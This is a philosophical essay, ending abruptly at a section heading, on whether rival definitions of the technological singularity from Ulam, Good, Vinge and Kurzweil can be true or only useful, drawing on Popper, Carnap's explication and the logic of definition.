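# Can the word "singularity" be judged true or false, or only useful?

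## What the word has meant, and what a definition can do

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future in which technology, especially machine intelligence, changes human life so quickly or so deeply that past experience is no longer a guide to what comes next. Futurists and science-fiction writers borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics in the second half of the twentieth century and gave it different meanings. Some meant a quantity that goes to infinity, while others meant accelerating technological change, a limit to what people can foresee, or machines that improve machines. People who argue about the singularity therefore tend to argue about the definition too, often as if one definition were true and the rest were mistakes. Whether a definition can be true depends on what kind of definition it is.

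Someone who says "By 'singularity' I mean the moment when a machine first outdoes every human being at every intellectual task" is defining a word, while someone who says "A singularity will happen by 2045" is making a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. The year comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the singularity around then, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* (2005). AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his reasoning, says he based the date largely on a hardware extrapolation (by the early 2030s a thousand dollars should buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second) and a guess at how much computation it takes to disrupt human society. If hardware progress stalled, or the guess were far too low, 2045 would pass without a singularity.

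The first speaker runs no such risk. A listener may object that hardly anyone else uses the word her way, or that "every intellectual task" is hopelessly vague. Both objections may be fair, but neither shows that she means something other than what she says she means. She could be lying about her intentions, but that would be a falsehood about her, not about machines. No one can check the second speaker's forecast without a definition, because a listener who does not know what he means by "a singularity" does not know what to look for in 2045.

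### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for instance because it has no value there and grows past every bound nearby. The usual example, which appears in the Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, is y = 1/x as x shrinks towards zero. At x = 0.1, y is 10, and at one millionth it is a million. y grows without limit as x approaches zero, but has no value at zero because division by zero is undefined. The same thing can happen over time. If a quantity in a model grows as 1/(T − t), where t is today's date and T is a fixed future date, it passes every limit before T arrives. Growth without limit before a definite date is called a finite-time singularity.

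Exponential growth is finite on every date. Something that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years and about a million times larger after twenty, and after a century the multiple has thirty-one digits. On a chart, this is easy to confuse with growth that becomes infinite at a finite time, because both curves end up looking almost vertical. Several of the writers who made the word "singularity" famous were describing exponentials.

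Physicists use the word for a place where the equations of a theory produce infinities. The best-known case is the centre of a black hole, where general relativity predicts that the mass of a collapsed star is compressed to zero volume. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* describes such a point as one where an equation approaches infinity and no longer gives physically useful results. Such an infinity is primarily a fact about the model, and may only mean that physicists have applied the model outside the conditions it suits.

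A black hole also has an event horizon, a boundary from within which no light can escape. In its account of the metaphor, the Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking, distinguishes the horizon, where things vanish from view, from the singularity, the "beyond-dense anomaly" in the middle at which, in Stephen Hawking's words, the laws of science and the ability to predict the future would break down. Futurists have been less careful, and when they say that nobody can see past the singularity, they usually mean the horizon, which is an ordinary finite surface. Kurzweil himself points out that the forces are enormous but finite anywhere one could measure them.

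Anyone who borrowed the word therefore had two ideas to draw on, an infinite quantity and a model that fails. These tend to occur together in physics, but a writer about the future can use either one without the other.

### The word in writing about the future

The word "singularity" entered discussion of the human future through an obituary. After the mathematician John von Neumann died in February 1957, Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not continue.

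That is the whole passage, and it gives little support to what later writers built on it. Ulam does not date the conversation. He puts no quotation marks around the sentence, although he does put them around the remark just before it, in which von Neumann wondered whether humanity might some day lose its curiosity about science. In a letter to Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) called the first draft of the memoir "written in haste". The phrase may be von Neumann's or Ulam's. Both men would have known that "essential singularity" is a technical term in complex analysis for something stranger than the singularity of 1/x at zero. However small a circle one draws around an essential singularity, the function inside it comes as close as one likes to every complex number. Nothing in the text shows that they meant the term strictly, but if they did, it suggests wild behavior more than infinite size.

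Kurzweil quotes the sentence as von Neumann's own and takes from it the idea that human progress is exponential. But Ulam's phrase "ever accelerating" does not imply an exponential, because it fits 1/(T − t) and many gentler curves equally well.

The British statistician Irving John Good reached the subject by thinking about machines, and he did not use the word "singularity". In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly follow. The better-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which opens with the view that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) reprinted the central passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. In it, Good defines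 an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. He argues that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than its makers, and its products would be better still. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that the first ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century.

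Good's argument has a gap between its last two steps. Even if each machine can design a better one, it may be only slightly better. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the total gain approaches a fixed limit. The conclusion therefore also requires that returns not shrink too fast, but Good writes "unquestionably" instead of stating that premise. He may well have been right about the returns, but that has to be found out by investigation, since no definition of "ultraintelligent" can establish it.

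Vinge brought the two lines together. In *Vernor Vinge*, a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, he said he had first used "singularity" in this way in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The first printed use was an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which Vinge lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* reproduces the key lines. Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will have reached "a kind of singularity", a transition as impenetrable as the space-time at the centre of a black hole. He was worried partly as a novelist, because he could no longer extrapolate honestly to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, a novelist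 would need a nuclear war before then to keep the world simple enough to understand.

Ten years later Vinge gave the idea its standard statement in a paper for a symposium held by NASA's Lewis Research Center, published in the proceedings, *Vision-21* (1993). He argues that technology is about to produce entities with greater than human intelligence, and lists four ways this could happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He thinks it fair to call this event a singularity, and names it "the Singularity" for the purposes of his paper. He describes it as a point where people must discard their models. Von Neumann, as Vinge reads him, was still thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and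 thinks that without it people would merely face a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

In the same paper, Vinge says he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also describes how this forecast could fail. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers then believed, hardware in the early 1990s might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, performance curves would start to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. People would have very powerful signal processors, but no machine would ever "wake up".

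Vinge took the idea of a failed model from mathematics and physics and mostly dropped the infinity. The clearest evidence is a statement by Vinge that the Australian writer Damien Broderick quoted in his book *The Spike* and then pasted into a mailing-list discussion, where Lee Corbin (2001) quoted it again in *RE: What is the singularity?*. In it, Vinge explains that he had used the term for "a place where a model of physical reality fails", and that the unknowability of things near a singularity in general relativity had also attracted him. He adds, "I don't necessarily see any vertical asymptotes." (A vertical asymptote is a vertical line that a curve such as 1/x gets ever closer to without touching.) Although the quotation is indirect, it agrees with what Vinge said elsewhere. In a 2003 interview with Blaschke, he again put beings smarter than humans at the centre, and said that the event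 earns the name because the world afterwards is "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it.

Others had already defined the singularity by the speed of change, without claiming that what followed would be unknowable. *What is the Singularity?* (2001), an introduction to the idea by John Smart, a futurist who studies acceleration, describes technological change becoming "effectively instantaneous" from the standpoint of present-day people in some 20 to 140 years. Smart mentions the proposal that later events must be incomprehensible to those people, but disagrees with it.

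Kurzweil's 2005 definition reached the largest audience. He describes the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and its impact so deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". Vinge had described an event rather than a period. Kurzweil's definition mentions neither machines nor intelligence, though the surrounding chapter discusses both at length. In his models the rate of progress doubles every decade, and he calculates that the twenty-first century will therefore see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He states twice in the chapter that growth rates will remain mathematically finite and will look like a rupture only to people whose minds have not been enhanced. His view on prediction falls between Vinge's and Smart's, since he considers it difficult but not impossible to look past the event horizon.

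### Four senses

Nikola Danaylov's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (2012) begins with an editor's 1847 worries about a calculating machine and leaves the last entry for the reader to fill in. It also describes three schools that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished in 2007: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Adding the strict mathematical sense gives four meanings, which cover nearly everything on Danaylov's list. The table shows what "a singularity will happen by 2045" would mean under each.

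| Sense | What the word picks out | Early statement | What would make "by 2045" false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-time singularity | A quantity in a model grows without limit before a definite date | The mathematics of 1/x; Ulam borrows the vocabulary but names no quantity | The quantity is still finite when the date has passed |
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself and so keeps speeding up | Ulam's report of von Neumann; Kurzweil | The pace levels off, or human life goes on much as before |
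| Prediction horizon (also "event horizon") | People cannot foresee or understand what follows greater-than-human intelligence | Vinge | No such intelligence exists, or people foresee its effects reasonably well |
| Intelligence explosion | Machines able to design better machines start a runaway rise in intelligence | Good | No machine designs its successors, or the gains shrink and the rise peters out |

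Vinge's glut of technical riches helps distinguish the senses of "singularity". Suppose that invention keeps speeding up until 2045, that human scientists with obedient computers do all of it, and that no machine or enhanced person ever outthinks them. Medicine, energy and travel change past recognition. This would be a singularity in the sense of accelerating change, and it would fit Kurzweil's one-sentence definition. It would not be an intelligence explosion, because no machine designs anything on its own. Nor would it be a prediction horizon, because there is no greater-than-human intelligence and every growth curve stays finite. Two people in 2045 could therefore agree on every fact about their world and still disagree about whether the singularity had come.

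A single writer may use the word in several senses. Yudkowsky associates Vinge with the event horizon. Danaylov thinks Vinge belongs equally with the intelligence explosion, and the 1993 paper is good evidence for this, since it quotes Good at length and mentions an "intellectual runaway". Kurzweil says that the singularity "has many faces", and within one chapter he describes a nearly vertical curve, machines that keep improving their own design, and an event horizon. Ulam's single sentence includes acceleration, a mathematical image and a limit beyond which life as people know it stops, so it is not surprising that very different authors have claimed it as a precursor.

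### Three kinds of definition

The history of "planet" shows what people can be doing when they define a word. Until 2006 astronomers had no agreed definition, only a list of nine planets. Then in 2005 a team led by Michael Brown announced Eris, a body beyond Neptune of roughly Pluto's size. Astronomers had to either add Eris to the list, and very likely more bodies later, or justify listing Pluto but not Eris. In August 2006 members of the International Astronomical Union met in Prague and voted that a planet of the solar system must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto meets the first two conditions but not the third, because it shares its region with many other icy bodies, so the union moved it to a new class of dwarf planets.

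Pluto's mass, orbit and moons did not change that day. But "Pluto is a planet", which had been true in the English of 2005, was false in the union's new vocabulary. This is not a contradiction, because the same words now expressed a different statement.

A lexical definition is a report of how people use a word. "In 2005, English speakers used 'planet' for nine bodies, Pluto among them" is such a report. Schoolbooks from the time confirm it, and they would have refuted it if none had listed Pluto. Lexical definitions can therefore be true or false as claims about speakers. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction gives a lexical definition of the singularity as the point at which technological innovation radically transforms society, especially the point at which artificial general intelligence outpaces human intelligence, and supports it with dated quotations from 1983 to 2011. The editors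 also invite correction by asking, under "research requirements", for any use earlier than 1983. They evidently don't count Ulam's 1958 phrase as the same use, although one of their quotations, from Vinge, mentions it.

A stipulative definition is a decision to use a word in a stated way. A geologist may write that in her paper "planet" will cover every body below the size of a star that gravity has made round, which includes Pluto and the Moon. Some planetary scientists, among them Alan Stern, who led the first mission to Pluto, prefer a definition along these lines and have never accepted the vote. A stipulation is neither true nor false, so no new photograph of Pluto could settle their disagreement with the union. It can still be unclear, inconsistent, or useless for the work in hand, and an author can break it by later using the word in another sense. Good's opening words, "Let an ultraintelligent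 machine be defined", explicitly introduce a stipulation. Vinge's "for the purposes of this paper" does too, and also limits the definition to that paper.

The vote in Prague fell between the two. The members knew they were about to change usage, so they were not reporting it, but they were not free to pick any meaning they liked either, because a "planet" that left out Jupiter would have helped nobody. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of activity explication. In his *Logical Foundations of Probability* of 1950, an explication replaces a vague concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose, and keeps enough of the old concept for people to recognise the new one as its successor. We judge an explication by how well it serves its purpose, and facts bear on that judgment. The astronomer Steven Soter calculated in 2006 that the Earth has more than a million times the mass of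 everything else in its orbital zone, while Pluto has less than a tenth of the mass of the rest of its own. By this measure, an enormous gap separates the eight planets from Pluto and its neighbours. Drawing the boundary of the word there was still a choice, but one that astronomers can defend by pointing to the gap they discovered.

No official body has voted on a definition of "singularity", as astronomers did for "planet" in Prague in 2006. A possible explication would be "the first year in which machines, without human help, do most of the work of designing the next generation of machines". It is more exact than anything in Vinge or Kurzweil and plainly descends from Good, but it leaves out much that Vinge and Kurzweil cared about. Whether it would be worth adopting depends on what it is for. In 2001 Corbin, having just read Broderick's account of what Vinge had meant, asked him how people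 "ought to use the term", and whether "singularity", "the singularity" and "the Singularity" should perhaps differ. Old issues of *Omni* can show how Vinge used the word, but somebody still has to decide how people ought to use it.

### Word, concept and claim

Much of the confusion comes from failing to separate a word, a concept and a claim. "Singularity" is a word, with a spelling and a history. A concept is an idea used to sort things into those that fit it and those that do not. A claim describes how the world is, was or will be, and only a claim can be proved wrong by what happens in a year like 2045.

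Words and concepts do not match one to one. The four senses of "singularity" are four concepts that share a word, and such concepts can also appear under other names. Good had the concept of an intelligence explosion but, as Danaylov notes, never called it a singularity. Broderick wrote a book about runaway technological change and called it "the Spike". If every later author had adopted Broderick's term, the choice of name would not have changed the future.

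Concept and claim are harder to tell apart because authors put claims inside their definitions. Vinge holds that people today cannot know what the world will be like after superhuman intelligence arrives, and he gives this as the reason for the name. Smart denies that the aftermath must be incomprehensible. He is disputing a claim about what people can work out, though he seems to be rejecting Vinge's definition, and he could still dispute it if both men stopped using the word. The SF Encyclopedia raises the same issue when it discusses stories in which the new intelligence is incomprehensible "by definition". If the singularity is defined that way, the sentence "nobody will understand what comes after the singularity" cannot be refuted, but it is also no longer a forecast, because a superhuman machine whose actions people understood quite well would not count. The uncertainty is now about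 whether anything will ever meet the definition.

Good's 1965 passage is easier than most to separate into a definition and two claims. He coined the term "ultraintelligent machine", and the concept is clear enough to use even though no such machine existed when he wrote. His first claim was that one would, more probably than not, be built before the end of the twentieth century. None was, but he gave only odds, and a single miss does not show that the odds were bad. His second claim was that if anyone builds such a machine, an intelligence explosion will follow. Because that claim is conditional, the missed date does not affect it. Nor does it affect the definition, which is why writers sixty years later can still use the definition without accepting his dates.

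## The view that definitions are useful or not, but never true

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine outlasted his forecast because the definition contained no prediction. Several twentieth-century philosophers generalized from cases like this, holding that people should ask whether a proposed meaning serves their purpose rather than whether it is true.

Karl Popper stated the view most combatively. In the eleventh chapter of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he called the problem of definitions an "inexhaustible source of confusion". The same line opens the abridgement *Open Society condensed Chapter 11 Essentialism* (2006). He blamed Aristotle for teaching people to ask "What is X?" and expect the answer to give the thing's essence. Popper thought scientists read definitions from right to left, so they treat "A puppy is a young dog" as an answer to "What shall we call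 a young dog?" rather than to "What is a puppy?" Without the word "puppy", a zoologist would write longer sentences but know just as much about dogs.

On this view, a writer should first describe something worth discussing, such as machines that design better machines in a runaway sequence, and then ask whether it needs a short name, rather than start by asking "What is the singularity?" Popper added that defining every term cannot make a discussion precise, because each definition contains more words that would need defining. Geologists use "sand dune" without difficulty although they have never settled how high a dune must be, and they give the height in feet when it matters.

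In *Definition*, the Oxford philosopher Richard Robinson (1950) wanted to help people make better definitions. He treated lexical definition as a kind of history, and stipulation as closer to a request to readers. Such requests can burden readers, and he advised writers to stipulate as little as they could.

Yudkowsky's *Disputing Definitions* (2008) describes a quarrel between two people who ignore this view. Albert believes that a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound, and Barry denies it. They agree about what happens in the forest, but by "sound" Albert means vibrations in the air, while Barry means something that somebody hears. Each finds a dictionary entry in his favour, but this doesn't settle the quarrel, because lexicographers record usage and people use the word both ways. Yudkowsky then imagines a time traveller who arrives before the quarrel and asks the two men how "sound"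 should be defined. Neither can see why it matters, and Barry suggests flipping a coin.

A companion post, Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words* (2008), turns the lesson into a procedure in which speakers avoid the troublesome word and its synonyms and instead describe what they expect to observe. Albert and Barry then have nothing left to argue about. If they had been arguing over whether Socrates would die after drinking hemlock, they would still disagree, because only one of them would expect him to die. Yudkowsky guesses that at least half of any gathering of futurists would agree that artificial intelligence will arrive within thirty years, and that banning the term might expose very different expectations.

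### The argument, premise by premise

Put in steps and applied to the singularity, the argument runs as follows.

1. Anyone who defines a word is reporting how people use it, deciding how to use it, or doing some of each.
2. A report of usage is true or false, but only as a claim about speakers.
3. A decision about usage is neither true nor false.
4. People who disagree over the definition of "singularity" are disagreeing about how to use the word from now on.
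5. A decision about usage can serve its purpose well or badly.
6. Therefore people should judge rival definitions of "singularity" by how well they serve a purpose, and not by whether they are true.

Premise 1 leaves out "real definitions", which many philosophers have believed in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) mentions a chemist who discovers the definition of gold. John Locke would have said that she is looking for gold's real essence, the hidden constitution on which its colour and weight depend. Robinson thought the term "real definition" lumped together different activities. Following him, one can separate the chemist's discovery that every atom of gold has 79 protons, which is a true statement about gold, from chemists' later decision to define the word by that fact. This reply works well for "singularity", since nobody has a specimen to examine. It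 is less secure for gold, because people seem to have been talking about that metal all along, whatever its make-up turned out to be.

Logicians have disagreed about premise 2. Edwards (1966), in *The Truth and Falsity of Definitions*, found textbooks on both sides. Wesley Salmon held in his that a definition, even one in a dictionary, is a proposal and therefore neither true nor false. Francis Parker and Henry Veatch took the definition to be a phrase such as "unmarried adult male", which asserts nothing on its own. Edwards replies that people who use dictionaries supply the missing verb and read the entry as "'bachelor' means 'unmarried adult male'", a complete statement that a study of English speakers could refute. He grants Salmon that dictionaries also guide what people say next, but statements of fact can do that too. A father who tells his small son that the radiator is hot is both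 informing him and warning him. Edwards seems right about this, so the claim that definitions are never true needs an exception for dictionary entries. That exception covers only how people use a word, so an accurate dictionary entry for "singularity" would not be evidence about what will happen in 2045.

Premise 3 faces a puzzle because deciding what a word means appears to produce truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, coins "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Once readers accept the coinage, "raimexes are rational" is true, and even certain, but nobody learns from it whether any raimexes exist. According to Yudkowsky, this is because whatever is true by definition is true in all possible worlds, so noticing it cannot help people work out which world they live in.

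That explanation is slightly too broad, as an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke shows. Suppose the police give an unknown killer the name "Jack the Ripper", meaning the man who committed certain murders. If one man did commit them, the police can be sure that Jack the Ripper did, although this doesn't help them find him. Yet that man might have died in infancy and killed nobody, so the sentence "Jack the Ripper committed the murders" is not true in every possible world.

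Premise 4 is only partly right. Danaylov's list includes a passage by the futurist Michael Anissimov, from a piece in which he complained that people were diluting a perfectly good concept. Anissimov maintained that the "original definition" centres on a greater-than-human intelligence that speeds up progress, and excludes life extension, nanotechnology in general and flying cars. The word "original" makes this a historical claim that readers can check. It is true if the history begins with Vinge, but not if it begins with Ulam's sentence of 1958, which does not mention intelligence. Even if Anissimov is right about the history, later writers may have good reasons to define the word differently. His wish that they keep to the original definition is a proposal, and premise 4 applies to that part of what he wrote.

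Hardly anyone would deny premise 5. The weak point is the step from there to the conclusion. That step assumes that if definitions cannot be true or false, they can be judged only by how well they serve a purpose. But logicians also test definitions by standards that do not depend on anyone's purposes.

### How a definition can fail without being false

The traditional account in the Stanford Encyclopedia imposes two conditions on stipulative definitions. One, eliminability, requires that readers be able to turn any sentence containing the new word into an equivalent sentence without it. "Puppy" passes because "young dog" can replace it. The Encyclopedia's example of a failure is "x is G if x is greater than y and less than 10", which doesn't specify y. The number 5 is a G if y is 3, but not if y is 7.

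Some definitions of the singularity leave a variable unspecified. "The moment when change becomes too fast to follow" doesn't specify who is trying to follow it. Kurzweil expects change to look like a rupture only to people with unenhanced minds, so under this definition the singularity could have arrived for an unenhanced person but not for her enhanced neighbour in the same year. Smart's definition avoids this problem by measuring the speed of change from the standpoint of present-day people.

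The other condition, conservativeness, requires that adding the word not let us prove anything in the old vocabulary that we couldn't prove before. Introducing a term shouldn't be enough to establish a fact about the moon, and it can't make Mercury larger than Venus.

The classic objection to this view comes from the logician Arthur Prior's short 1960 paper "The Runabout Inference-Ticket". Prior defined a connecting word, "tonk", by two rules. From any statement A, one may infer "A tonk B", for any statement B. From "A tonk B", one may infer B. The first rule is valid for "or", since "it is raining" implies "it is raining or snowing". The second is valid for "and", since "it is raining and cold" implies "it is cold". But together the rules allow anyone who accepts "tonk" to prove any sentence. From "two and two are four", one may infer "two and two are four tonk two and two are five", and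 from that, "two and two are five".

The two rules for "tonk" are not false, because rules are not assertions. "Tonk" fails conservativeness but satisfies eliminability. Since the rules let people prove every sentence, people can also prove that any two sentences are equivalent, so every sentence containing "tonk" has an equivalent without it.

Ordinary prose can go wrong in a similar way when an author applies a word on slight evidence and then draws large conclusions from it. Suppose a futurist stipulates that a year counts as "singular" if computing power per dollar doubles during it, and elsewhere that machines design their own successors in singular years. A reader could then check chip prices and conclude that machines are designing their successors, without looking at any design work. The futurist has treated a factual claim as part of the word's meaning.

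Some philosophers defend one exception to the rule that definitions must be conservative. Hume's Principle is the statement that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when the Fs can be paired one to one with the Gs. Bob Hale and Crispin Wright regard it as a definition of "the number of", although it can be used to prove that there are at least a million objects, or any other finite number. Unlike "tonk", it does not lead to absurdity. *Implicit Definition and the A Priori* (2000) notes that adding it to second-order logic gives a system that is consistent if second-order arithmetic is. But George Boolos found a principle of the same general form that is consistent by itself and contradicts Hume's Principle, and conservative definitions cannot conflict in this way. Philosophers who want the exception have therefore had to argue for it at length, and a futurist whose definition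 yields facts about the future should argue for it too.

### Good's definition and Kurzweil's

Good's 1965 definition of "ultraintelligent machine" passes both tests. Readers can replace the term in any later sentence with the longer phrase that defines it, and they learn nothing from the definition alone about what engineers will build. Good then argues that such a machine would lead to an intelligence explosion. With the term replaced, his conclusion becomes "if a machine far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity, an intelligence explosion will follow". A critic can accept Good's definition and still doubt this conclusion, because the machine might already be close to the best that any designer could achieve.

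Kurzweil wrote his definition in the future tense, using the phrase "will be so rapid" for the pace of change. The next sentence, which Danaylov also reproduces, adds that this epoch will transform the concepts that give meaning to people's lives, and even death. A reader who accepts the definition as written also accepts that such a period is coming, which is what a sceptic about Kurzweil would most want to question.

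Much of the difference between Good and Kurzweil lies in the grammatical article each uses. Good defines "*an* ultraintelligent machine", a general term, and logicians allow anyone to introduce a general term without showing that anything fits it. Kurzweil writes about "*the* singularity", which behaves like a name. The standard rules for defining names, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, require a proof that exactly one thing fits the description. Logics that permit empty names drop the requirement to prove existence, but an author who relies on them must still argue that the name refers to something. Kurzweil does offer arguments, mostly from growth curves, but by writing "the singularity" he invites readers to accept the conclusion before they have weighed them.

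A definition that contains a prediction is easy to repair by separating the two. The definition can say that a period is a singularity if technological change during it is so rapid, and its effects so deep, that human life is irreversibly transformed. A separate sentence can then predict that a singularity will begin around 2045. If none begins around then, the prediction is wrong, but the definition is unaffected. The repaired definition is still hard to apply because "irreversibly" covers everything that happens afterwards, so people who lived through the change could not be sure for a long time that it would last.

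### Carnap's criteria and the four senses

The definition "a singularity is a Tuesday" passes both logical tests, but nobody should adopt it. Choosing among definitions that pass these tests requires something like the four criteria that Carnap proposed in 1950.

He called the old, vague concept the explicandum. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* reports his reason for not calling an explication correct or incorrect. Because the explicandum is inexact, no exact concept can match it exactly. Carnap asked four things of the replacement:

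- Similarity: it should apply to much the same cases as the old concept. Commentators dispute this criterion more than the others, because it is hard to compare anything with a vague original.
- Exactness: its rules of use should leave little room for rival readings.
- Fruitfulness: it should figure in many general statements, such as empirical laws or mathematical theorems.
- Simplicity: the definition should be simple. Carnap ranked this below the rest.

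W. V. O. Quine made the scheme more practical with an example from set theory. Mathematicians need ordered pairs, in which (1, 2) differs from (2, 1). They require only that two pairs be the same exactly when their first members match and their second members match. Kazimierz Kuratowski's definition of (x, y) as the set {{x}, {x, y}} meets this requirement, and so do other definitions that use quite different sets. Kuratowski's definition also makes x a member of a member of the pair, which the requirement doesn't call for, but mathematicians do not mind this side effect. They also do not need to find out which definition describes what a pair really is. The ordered pair is perhaps the best evidence in this literature for the usefulness view, because incompatible definitions of it work equally well.

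The table applies Carnap's criteria to the four senses of "singularity". The explicandum is the loose word in writing about the future.

| Sense | Similarity to past use | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-time singularity | Low. Vinge saw no need for vertical asymptotes, and Kurzweil's growth rates stay finite | High. Either a quantity in the model passes every limit before a definite date or it does not | High for models, where theorems say which growth laws blow up; doubtful for the world, where models break down first | High. It needs one quantity and one date |
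| Accelerating change | High. It fits Ulam's sentence and much of Kurzweil | Low until an author names a quantity and a threshold | Medium. With a measure, people can compare decades and industries; without one, they cannot | Medium. The idea is plain, but an index of all technology needs many arbitrary weights |
| Prediction horizon | High. It is Vinge's own reason for choosing the word | Low. It leaves open who is predicting, what they predict and how well they must do | Low. A statement that models fail gives little to build further models on | High. One sentence conveys it |
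| Intelligence explosion | Medium to high. It fits Good and much of Vinge, but not a transformation that people bring about themselves | Medium. Observers can check who designed a machine, but "runaway" needs a threshold | High. It leads to conditional questions, such as how large each gain must be for growth to continue | Medium. It needs usable notions of intelligence and design |

Some of these marks can be challenged. The prediction horizon got a low mark for fruitfulness, but it rests on a general principle that LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky founded, attributes to Vinge: to predict an agent, one must be at least as smart as the agent. That would be a substantial law if it held, but it seems too strong. A beginner at chess cannot predict a grandmaster's moves, but she can confidently predict that she will lose. A better version of the prediction horizon would specify which features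 of the future are supposed to be hidden, and would also deserve higher marks for exactness.

No sense of "singularity" is best on all of Carnap's criteria, and he ranked simplicity last but did not say how to weigh the others against each other. The finite-time singularity is the most exact sense but the furthest from what futurists usually mean. Someone who cares most about continuity with Vinge would choose the prediction horizon, while the intelligence explosion would be better for a research programme.

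In 1963 Peter Strawson objected to explication in general. He argued that philosophers who answer a question about an everyday concept by supplying a scientific one have changed the subject instead of solving the problem. If a woman asks whether the world will still make sense to her grandchildren, a theorem about 1/(T − t) does not answer her. Strawson is right about her case, but his point does not count against every explication. Quine's approach suggests a way to deal with the objection by establishing what people used the old word for, then checking whether the new concept can serve the same purpose. Her question is about what people will be able to understand, so a more precise concept of a prediction horizon might serve that purpose.

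### Useful for what, and to whom?

Critics of the usefulness view can argue that if one definition suits the grandmother and another suits the mathematician, calling a definition "useful" is incomplete unless one also says for whom and for what purpose. The following three people have different uses for the word "singularity".

Novelists want to know what they can plausibly write about, and in 1983 Vinge could no longer write honestly about the distant future. The definition of the singularity as a prediction horizon describes his difficulty well. Its vagueness didn't matter to him, because he never had to establish the date on which the future became unpredictable.

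A forecaster who has bet on "a singularity by 2045" needs a definition that lets a neutral referee decide who won when the year ends. The prediction horizon would not work, because the parties would keep arguing about whether anyone had foreseen events "reasonably well". The finite-time singularity is the most exact of the four senses but the worst for a bet, because no instrument will ever record an infinite quantity and whoever bets on one can never collect. A narrow version of the intelligence explosion would do better, for instance "machines working without human direction did more than half of the design work on the best-selling processor of 2045". Even then, the parties would have to agree in advance on how to measure design work.

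The third is a campaigner who wants voters to demand controls on artificial intelligence. The philosopher David Hitchcock, introducing a guide to definition in 2020, counts advocating a position among the everyday uses of definitions. The campaigner might define the singularity as "the moment when machines will slip from our control". This definition is short and memorable. Like Kurzweil's, it breaches conservativeness, because anyone who accepts it also accepts that the moment will come, though that may suit her purpose.

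This case is harder for the view than the other two, because it suggests that a misleading definition can be a very good one. One reply is that the definition may be excellent for her but bad for the voters, who also use the word and want to know how likely the loss of control is. The other reply relies on the logical conditions. Whether a definition is conservative does not depend on anyone's aims, and checking this identifies the words in which she has made a forecast. Once a critic has restated the forecast as a separate sentence, she has to defend it with evidence like anybody else. Neither reply proves that her aim is wrong or that she should be more candid, because those are moral questions that a theory of definition does not answer.

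Whether a definition is useful for a given purpose is a matter of fact, not taste. "This definition lets a referee settle the bet" is a claim about the world, and it may be false. The parties can test it before they put up any money by giving ten referees the same invented account of the year 2045 and asking each for a verdict. If the referees split five to five, the definition has failed, and the forecaster who thought it clear was mistaken. It can also be true that a definition suits a novelist but not a forecaster, because they need it for different purposes.

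Edwards makes a related point against Salmon, who held that a definition has only the force of a proposal. That thesis is itself a statement about definitions, and Salmon evidently thought it true. So people who hold that definitions are useful or not, but never true, still need true and false statements about what definitions do. The campaigner needs them too. If her definition makes voters think of black holes and lose interest, her belief that it would move them was false, even though she was free to define the word as she liked.

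## The view that the word has a correct meaning

Yudkowsky himself argued about the meaning of a word eight years before he invented Albert and Barry. In December 1999 Michael Swaine, a columnist at a programmers' magazine, described the singularity as rapid change that leads to a "massive failure in the art of predicting the future". In a reply printed under the heading "The True Name of the Singularity" in Dr. Dobb's Journal's *Letters* (2000), Yudkowsky conceded that people "nowadays" often use the word as Swaine did, but denied that this is its historical meaning. He wrote that the word "really means" that minds more intelligent than human beings appear and cause people's predictions to fail.

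People who claim that a word has a correct meaning may be arguing that its first users gave it that meaning and later users departed from it. Or they may be arguing that the word names a real event, so an account of the event can be right or wrong whatever the first users believed. Yudkowsky appealed to the event in 1998 and made the historical argument in 2000. The two arguments can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that machines smarter than any human arrive gradually, and people continue to predict the effects fairly well. Under the meaning that Yudkowsky's letter attributes to Vinge, there has been no singularity, because predictions never broke down. But if the word names an event that Vinge merely noticed, the singularity has happened, and Vinge was wrong about what it would be like.

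### Who used the word first

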